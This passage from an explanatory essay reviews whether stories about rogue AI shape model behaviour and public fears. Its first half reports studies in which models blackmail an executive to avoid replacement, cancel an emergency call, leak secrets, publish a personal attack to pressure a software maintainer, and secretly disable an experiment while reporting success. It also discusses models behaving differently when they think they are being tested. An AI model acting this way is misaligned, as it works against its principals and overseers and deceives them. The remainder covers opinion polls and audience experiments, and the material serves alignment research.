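| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI affected the models' choices. Removing it improved those choices, and adding examples of well-behaved AI improved them far more. Adding examples of badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, and none on questions without matching documents. Ordinary web text may already contain so many descriptions of badly behaved machines that adding more makes little difference.

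A model that picked answers at random would be wrong half the time, so the 45% and 51% rates show that the models had little preference for the safe option, not that they strongly preferred rebellion. The model trained on almost no text about AI did prefer the safe option, perhaps because ordinary writing about people portrays deception and disobedience as bad.

After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added those documents only near the end of the original training, some of the harm lasted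 through post-training.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from science fiction. The filter removed news and research as well as films, and the artificial documents included scientific papers, lectures and textbook chapters as well as stories and plot summaries. An essay warning that AI may deceive its makers could have the same influence as a novel about an AI that does. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because of the cost, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions instead of real tasks. The good examples didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on bad behavior in narrow tasks.

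### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* tests are the best-known experiments in which models behave like film computers. In the main scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI that reads and sends email for a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to have Alex wiped and replaced, and is having an affair. Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, which the company no longer plans to put first. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail Johnson in 96 of 100 runs.

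The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. To test the conflict alone, they used another scenario, in which the model could leak military secrets to a rival company that shared the model's goal. The table gives results for five of the 16 models.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking secrets, with goal conflict only |
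|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

When the scenario contained neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked a secret, once in 100 runs. The models acted against people when the scenario gave them a reason to, rather than spontaneously turning on their employers as the machine does in the takeover storyline.

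GPT-4.1 resisted replacement only when replacement would defeat its goal, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain, because in the version with only a threat, the emails said that the new system had exactly the same priorities, so an agent that cared only about its task could have accepted replacement. In some runs the models' outputs expressed doubt about that claim, and in others they simply asserted that "self-preservation is critical". That assertion sounds like a drive to survive, but it could also be faulty reasoning or a line that the model associates with fictional AIs.

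The scenarios were deliberately contrived. Anthropic's researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They made the chief executive unreachable and implied that honest persuasion had already failed, so that blackmail appeared to be the only way for Alex to protect its goal. Models generally preferred ethical methods when these were available. In an even less realistic version, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Most of the models tested in this version canceled the call at least some of the time, which shows that their training had not given them a firm rule against killing.

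Alex kills or blackmails to keep its job or serve its assigned goal, not to rule anyone, which makes it more like HAL than Skynet. The high rates therefore provide little evidence about whether intelligent machines develop a desire for domination, but they are good evidence that models can work against the people in charge of them.

When Anthropic published the tests, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real case since then. A volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an autonomous AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The researchers also found new failures in simulations, including a model that objected to an AI experiment, secretly disabled it and reported success. They were searching for failures, so their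 results do not show how common such failures are.

### Anthropic blames the internet

In May 2026, Anthropic said on X that the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the statement, gives a more cautious and more specific explanation of how this happened.

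Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour in its safety training, other parts of the training might have had a harmful side effect, or the safety training might not have covered situations like Alex's. They favour the third. Nearly all the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools such as email. When placed in charge of a company's inbox, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in its original training. The researchers think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

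In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had improved the Claude character but not the model's general picture of AI. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude, however, so the training had not fully worked on that character either.

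The researchers also had a model write fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Training on these stories reduced misbehaviour, even though they were not about blackmail. Training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some stories showed AIs managing self-criticism or staying calm in difficult conversations. The researchers reasoned that a model which has learned its characters from human writing might benefit from examples of good mental health.

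This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the problem, since fiction could help even if something else was the cause. To show that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without those stories and put it in Alex's position. The models that Tice and colleagues trained without most AI text were too weak to work as agents, so they can't be used for this test.

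### What changed in Claude's training

Anthropic first trained the model on thousands of scenarios, similar to the test, in which an AI behaves well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate dropped to about 3%.

Another set of examples worked just as well with far less text. In these, a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted to do wrong. The success of such different examples suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass the test.

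A model can also pass the blackmail tests without learning to behave well more generally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like Alex's, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the tests, though it was more capable than Opus 4, so rising capability did not make blackmail inevitable. Anthropic now adds tools and more varied instructions to its safety training, even when the model doesn't need the tools, so that the training resembles more of the situations in which people use Claude.

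### Other explanations for the blackmail

Goal conflict and threats clearly mattered, since the blackmail stopped without them. But they explain when the models misbehaved better than they explain why the misbehavior took the form of blackmail. Fiction and goal conflict could both have contributed, because a conflict could provide the reason to act and a story could suggest what an AI does in that position.

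A model might also arrive at blackmail by reasoning, without drawing on any story. Blackmail is an obvious move for a model that has a goal and a deadline and knows a compromising secret, and the models often listed their options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. But a chain of thought isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, so these lists aren't enough to tell whether the model was calculating or imitating a character who calculates.

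The models may also have known that the scenario was fictional and played along. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed Johnson 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it said it was in an evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, though, so whatever led the model to call a scenario real may also have made it more likely to blackmail him.

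A model can play a role without believing that it is in a story. It could take on the character of a desperate AI and, as that character, treat the emails as real.

Kutasov and colleagues found little sign that rewarding results had caused the blackmail. If the reinforcement learning they studied had been the source, misbehaviour should have risen during it, but it fell. However, most of that training rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers also don't claim that better stories would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Reward hacking and blackmail may have different causes.

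### From small models to superintelligence

Because their models were small, Tice and colleagues could train several from scratch, which allowed them to identify a cause. Nobody knows how large the effect would be in a much more capable system. Earlier work suggests that what a model learns in its original training becomes harder to change as models grow, which would make stories more important. But developers now use much more reinforcement learning than Tice and colleagues did, and a superintelligence that learned mostly from the results of its own actions might be less influenced by anything people had written.

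The blackmail tests use more capable models, but they test a choice made within a few minutes, in a situation that people designed. They cannot show whether a model would pursue a goal for years, or whether it could overcome people trying to stop it. Kutasov and colleagues say that models are not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. A system capable enough to pose those risks might recognise the test and behave perfectly during it.

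Looking inside models could help with that problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active before the models' answers changed, and it was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat while still passing the main test. A similar method might reveal a hostile system that was waiting for an opportunity to act. But the researchers found the feature by comparing models before and after a brief round of training that they knew had gone wrong. A developer looking for a treacherous turn would have no example of a successful one to compare with, and so wouldn't know what warning sign to look for.

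## What surveys and interviews show about films and expectations

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry that AI could end humanity. Pollsters rarely ask where the worry comes from, so the evidence about films comes mainly from two American surveys carried out in 2020 and from interviews with students in Budapest.

### What the 2026 polls measured

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About half of them were very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned.

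A Politico poll from the same month produced a similar result, but the headlines about it differed widely. They included Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's stronger *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which does not necessarily mean they were terrified.

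Far fewer people expect extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Much of the gap between 27% and 73% probably exists because the polls asked different questions, since people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. The polls also covered different groups, and concern may have risen over the summer.

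Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% of all voters named AI and also thought it likely to cause human extinction. Another quarter thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups grew up with the same *Terminator* films, so the films alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. News and politics are likelier causes, although an old film might still affect how seriously someone takes a new warning.

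Some pollsters get closer to the takeover storyline by asking whether the danger comes from the machines or from the people who use them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a government using AI rather than a rebellious machine.

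Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control. That result doesn't show how many of them fear something like Skynet, since someone who just wants a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis would also agree.

None of these questions mentions a sudden awakening or a desire to rule. They measure fear of an outcome, so a viewer who expects a real Skynet and a researcher who expects an indifferent machine to kill people as a side effect could answer all of them identically. To find out how many people believe the storyline, pollsters would have to ask separately about the threshold, the change of motives, the wish to dominate and the quick takeover.

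### The first thing that comes to mind

Open questions better show what people picture, because respondents have to supply the answer themselves. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

The most common answer was robots, with 554 mentions, followed by computers, with 245. People mentioned science fiction in 203 answers, about 11% of the total, including *The Terminator* or Skynet in 35, *I, Robot* in 15 and HAL or *2001* in 10. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa got 45 mentions, more than Skynet. Fifty-six people, or about one in 35, thought of a takeover or the end of the world.

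Brewer and colleagues also looked for two frames, short storylines that tell an audience what an issue is about. In the "social progress" frame, AI solves problems and improves people's lives. In the "Pandora's box" frame, AI gets out of control or has catastrophic effects. Pandora's box appeared in 13% of answers and social progress in 9%, though the Pandora's box frame included worries about surveillance and lost jobs as well as takeover. Social progress was more common in news coverage, appearing in 55% of 114 stories about AI from that spring and summer, compared with 33% for Pandora's box.

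Only about 1% of respondents combined Pandora's box with science fiction, but more may connect the two. Many answers were only a word or a short phrase, and someone who writes "Terminator" may feel no need to add that it is dangerous. The 11% figure may also understate the influence of films, because a person who answered "robots" could have been picturing a factory arm, R2-D2 or the Terminator.

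For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans that same spring. Asked to pick from a list the images they associated with AI in entertainment, 647 people chose helpful robots, 527 killer robots and 427 self-aware robots. On a separate list of things AI can do, 624 ticked "replace human jobs" and 228 ticked "take over the world". More than twice as many people associated fictional AI with killer robots as believed that real AI could take over.

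People who mention a film when asked about AI may not be expressing fear. In the 2019 survey behind *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, researchers asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings AI brought to mind. They classed answers about AI taking over as "worrying" but put mentions of Skynet or *The Terminator* under "futuristic", a category for answers that could be positive or negative. One Australian was impressed by the technology's potential but thought it might also be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". Of all respondents, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, slightly fewer than from social media or television reports.

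### Whether science-fiction viewers are more worried

In the first round of Brewer and colleagues' survey, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it (University of Delaware, *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, 2020). If science fiction generally made people afraid of AI, its frequent viewers should have been less supportive than non-viewers.

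The films may not have caused the enthusiasm, since people who like technology probably also choose to watch films about it. Support for developing AI was also 12 points higher among people who used voice assistants (63%) than among those who did not (51%). After controlling for age, sex, education, politics, interest in technology news and several other factors, Brewer and colleagues found no significant link between watching science fiction and supporting AI.

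The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020 to get closer to cause and effect. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour), based on questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether. They then looked at what predicted people's autumn scores after accounting for their March scores. This is better evidence than a single survey because a long-standing enthusiasm for technology would already have raised the March score.

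People who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards support than otherwise similar people who seldom followed it. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in support.

Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. The table shows the autumn scores that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts for people at the extremes of each habit.

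| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Among people who kept up with technology news, science-fiction fans were more supportive of AI than non-viewers were. Among people who often discussed technology with family, friends or colleagues, fans were much less supportive and, at 1.77, slightly opposed on balance.

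Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news. Coverage of AI was mostly positive, so it may have made friendly fictional machines seem more plausible and hostile ones seem exaggerated. They made no prediction about conversation. They suggest that menacing machines may be more fun to talk about than helpful ones, so fans who talked a lot reinforced each other's doubts. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody recorded what the fans talked about.

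Neither result is strong evidence. Brewer and colleagues tested three interactions, including one between news and conversation, and adding all three to their model raised the share of variation in support it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. The average respondent watched science fiction and talked about technology only a few times a month, so probably few people were near the extremes in the table.

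The lack of an overall effect is hard to interpret too. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at fourteen would have formed an impression of it long before March 2020, and the second interview could only detect changes after that date. Also, few people have never seen such films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

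The survey question also covered all science fiction together, so someone who often watches *Star Trek*, with its likeable android Data, could give the same answer as someone who often watches *The Terminator*. Brewer and colleagues point out that the genre contains both friendly and hostile machines, which could shift viewers' opinions in opposite directions and leave no average effect. To separate these effects, researchers have to choose what people see, as the same team did with pictures of AI in an experiment within the 2020 survey.

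Attitudes have shifted since 2020, when Republicans were less supportive of AI than Democrats were. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The effect of news on science fiction fans may also have changed. If positive coverage made them more supportive of AI in 2020, warnings about rogue AI agents in 2026 could have the opposite effect by making fictional hostile machines seem more plausible.

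### People who find the films realistic

Whether viewers believe what they see may matter more than how much they watch. When Nader and colleagues asked whether entertainment represents AI realistically, 455 people agreed and 175 disagreed. The table compares the two groups, and its last two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer about their own optimism or feelings.

| Belief about real AI | Find the portrayals realistic | Find them unrealistic |
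|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |
| Could have an emotional relationship with one | 42% | 15% |

Nader and colleagues conclude that people who find the portrayals realistic are more likely to see AI as "an apocalyptic robot". But the difference is small, at 24% to 19%, and two groups of this size that did not really differ would show a gap at least that wide about one time in five. The researchers report a statistically significant relationship, perhaps because their test also included the many people who neither agreed nor disagreed, of whom, by subtraction, only about 15% thought AI could take over the world.

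The other gaps are larger. Those who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI and much more open to having a relationship with one. They were less likely to think it could take people's jobs or spy on them. Nader and colleagues suggest that films are full of robot uprisings and romances, while the news deals with jobs and privacy, so people who trust the films think about different things.

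Nader and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they could not check whether the belief about films came before the belief about AI. *The Matrix* might persuade a viewer that machines could take over, but someone who already thinks so, perhaps after reading about the intelligence explosion, has a good reason to call the film realistic. A general tendency to credit computers with great powers could also produce both answers.

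One of their results is that people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. This counts against the simple explanation that films persuade people of the idea, but it relies on people knowing where their ideas came from, and they often don't.

About 57% of respondents found the AI in the television series *Black Mirror* realistic, and 44% said the same of *2001*. The figures were lower for two of the best-known stories of machines seizing the world, at 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*.

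### Imagining a future and expecting it

A person can vividly picture a war with robots and still think it will never happen. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) designed the interviews in *Envisioning AI futures* around this distinction. In their terms, people imagine a future if they can describe it, however unlikely it seems, and expect it if they think it will probably happen.

Researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, who were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. They asked separately what the student actually expected.

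Films dominated the students' descriptions of bad futures. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know the rest. One student, asked to describe a distant negative future, answered, "Like the Matrix!"

Students could be influenced by the films without having watched them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another had picked up the idea of a takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight had mentioned it unprompted. Because non-viewers know the stories too, it is harder to measure the effect of films by comparing them with viewers, as Brewer and colleagues did.

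Fifty out of 60 is a far larger share than the 11% in the American survey, but the two figures measure different things. The Americans typed their first thought into a box, while the Hungarian students talked for at least half an hour and were asked to describe a very negative future, which probably brought film plots to mind. People can also mention a film without believing what it depicts.

Only two of the students called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it completely unrealistic. The rest thought it contained some truth that film-makers had exaggerated, often because a story needs conflict to attract an audience. They doubted that the worst futures would happen as the films show them, and typically placed any such future 100 to 200 years away. They took seriously a milder version of the same problem, such as people becoming too dependent on machines.

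### The imagination gap

Students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones, which involved dictatorships and collapsed civilisations. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but most could say little about what life would then be like. The most common theme was ease, with robots doing the washing-up and houses obeying spoken commands. Otherwise, the good futures resembled the present. Few students could name a film that helped them imagine one.

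Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to science fiction, which gives people ready-made plots and characters for a disaster but very few for a society that goes well. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. One explained that it is portrayed more often because a world where everyone is happy offers less drama.

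That student's comment also suggests another possible explanation. A burning city may be easier to describe than a contented society, whatever people have watched, because it is a definite event. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine good and bad futures for something that science fiction rarely covers, such as farming or dentistry. If the bad futures were easier to describe by the same margin, films about AI would not be the main cause of the gap. Vicsek and Pinter made no such comparison, so their interviews are stronger evidence that the gap exists than that films cause it.

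A few students found the films so relentlessly negative about AI that they became more positive about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If this is common, films about hostile machines could make some viewers more afraid and others less afraid, and a survey that reported only the average would show neither change. A few cases among 60 students are not enough to tell how common the effect is.

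Vicsek and Pinter suggest that the films may also lead people to take real warnings about AI less seriously, because the warnings sound like film plots. They also worry that people who place the danger a century or two away feel little urgency about it. That could help explain why most of the voters in Jain's survey who thought extinction likely didn't rank AI among their top issues, though voters may also have put more immediate problems first. The interviews didn't test whether the danger's apparent distance changed how anyone acted.

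### After ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, most students had little experience of AI beyond assistants such as Siri, which some didn't regard as real AI. They talked about AI in abstract terms and relied heavily on films. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or image generators, and they drew more on what these tools had done for them. They also talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. Several said their views had changed over time.

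Some students thought that using the tools had shown how exaggerated the films were, while others reasoned that if a program could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might be less far-fetched than they had assumed. Ideas about creativity also changed. Students in the first round often assumed that machines would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, while some in the second worried that they were already doing so.

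Using AI did little to help students imagine a good future. Many still struggled to describe one, and those who drew on their own experience tended to describe slightly better versions of tools they already had.

The second round involved different students, so the interviews can't show that any one person came to rely less on films. Other things had changed by then too, including the amount of news about AI. The students were also young, educated and living in a capital city, so older people or those who seldom use AI may still rely more on films.

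## What experiments on audiences show

Because people choose their own films, surveys can't separate a film's effect from the tastes that led people to watch it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees what. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 people and show a picture of a Terminator only to those who get heads. The two groups will contain about the same shares of engineers, pessimists and *Star Trek* fans, and will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If the people who saw the picture are then more worried, by more than chance would explain, the picture caused the difference.

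Researchers can show participants a picture or even a whole film, but they can't control which films people watch over twenty years. Most experiments so far therefore measure the added effect of a few minutes of reading or looking at pictures on people who already know the stories.

### The words "killer robots"

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a study of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, published in 2018. They explain in Good Authority, a political science site, that they checked whether opinions changed when the questions called the weapons killer robots. They also asked people which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, several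 of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the rest answered it afterwards.

Neither the frightening name nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. Carpenter reports in a separate post that support for a campaign against the weapons was also the same whether or not its name mentioned killer robots.

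Science fiction fans, meaning people who had seen a lot of these films, were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the questions about films first. Young and Carpenter did not control who had seen the films, so some other difference between fans and non-fans could explain the fans' greater opposition. The effect of being reminded of the films is better evidence that they matter, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. But the fans were a small group, and half the sample reported their viewing only after the questions on weapons, which might have influenced the films they remembered.

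The lack of an overall effect doesn't prove that films have never influenced the wider public. If the phrase "fully autonomous weapon" already makes people think of a Terminator, calling it a killer robot adds nothing. But only a few people in Young and Carpenter's study mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words, which is some evidence against this. The others gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

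Public opinion on autonomous weapons can still change. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments depends on the context, and that many of the scenarios involve terrorist targets, which may raise approval. The details of a mission may therefore affect opinion more than a frightening name for the weapon does. People can also oppose autonomous weapons without believing that machines will turn on humanity, since a weapon that obeys its owners perfectly can still kill the wrong people.

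### Pictures of Skynet

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures of film villains in an experiment within the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. They gave everyone a short definition of AI, then varied the text and pictures that came with it. In the "social progress" text, AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". In the "Pandora's box" text, it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Participants read one of these texts, both or neither.

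Some participants saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, others saw two real personal robots or two film villains, and the rest saw no pictures. The villains were a Terminator, shown with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the hostile AI in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions gave 16 groups of about 120 people each.

On the survey's scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read only the social progress text, 2.55 among those who read both texts, 2.50 among those who read neither and 2.41 among those who read only the Pandora's box text. The only statistically significant difference was between the two groups that read a single text, and it was small. If someone picked one person from each of these groups at random, the social progress reader would be more supportive about 55% of the time,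 compared with 50% if the texts had no effect.

The pictures made no clear difference on their own. If they had no effect, differences this large between the picture groups would still arise by chance about one time in four (p = .25). But they did matter in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the social progress text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the Pandora's box text. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people weren't sure what to conclude from a picture alone, and that a text with a similar message helped them interpret it.

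Chance could explain much of the gap of almost half a point. With 16 groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest, though it would be unlikely to put the two best-matched combinations of text and picture at the extremes. The texts and pictures together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's support. People who had just seen Skynet and read that AI could end humanity were still, on average, slightly more supportive than neutral. The two extreme groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap between them isn't the effect of Skynet alone.

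### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of warnings about extinction often say that the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested for this distraction in 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

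The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. In the third experiment, participants gave all three ratings.

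The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Three or four of these would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
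| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if about one reader in four moved up one point and the rest stayed the same.

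Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Readers in the second experiment rated the impact of present harms lower, but the third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise, so the drop may well have been due to chance.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms. Someone who thought the question was about human extinction would presumably rate it much higher, so many participants may have had something milder in mind.

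These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the charge is also that extinction displaces these problems in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. The experiments don't test this, because participants can rate both dangers as highly as they like. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. To test for displacement, researchers would have to study what editors and politicians drop when they cover or debate extinction.

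### Longer warnings

People might react more to a long article than to a few headlines. In the first half of 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong.

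The evidence on fear of losing control, the opinion closest to the takeover storyline, was inconclusive. One statement the researchers used was that people might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. They used different statements before and after the reading and didn't vary which came first, so a difference between the statements could have hidden a real change. They also compared people who read the warnings with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else.

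For their main comparison, the researchers tested two versions of neutral articles about AI on 718 other people. One described the systems as thinking and making decisions, and the other gave the same information in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to nearly all the opinions they measured, including fear of losing control. Films encourage audiences to see a computer as having a mind, but wording that did the same was not enough to make these readers expect people to lose control of AI.

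A live argument may be more persuasive than an article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

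The event was not a randomised experiment, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. Still, the newcomers' shift was much larger than any that Bingaman and colleagues produced with a sentence and two pictures. It also came from hearing reasons, which a picture of Skynet doesn't provide.

According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive on dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views about government safety nets. Vicsek and Pinter suspected that their students felt little urgency because they placed the danger a century or two away. Menon and Zhang asked about jobs and used much nearer dates, but their result suggests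 that moving the date closer may add only a little concern.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI to find out which would prompt people to act, for example by signing a petition. Each of 1,063 Americans saw random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers suspect that films have made AI takeover seem to belong to the world of "superhero villains" rather than to policy, but they didn't test this by varying whether people had films in mind. The ranking shows only that people found other messages more compelling than warnings about extinction, which they may still have believed. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly aims to mobilise the public, so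 they had a practical interest in finding messages that work.

### A whole film

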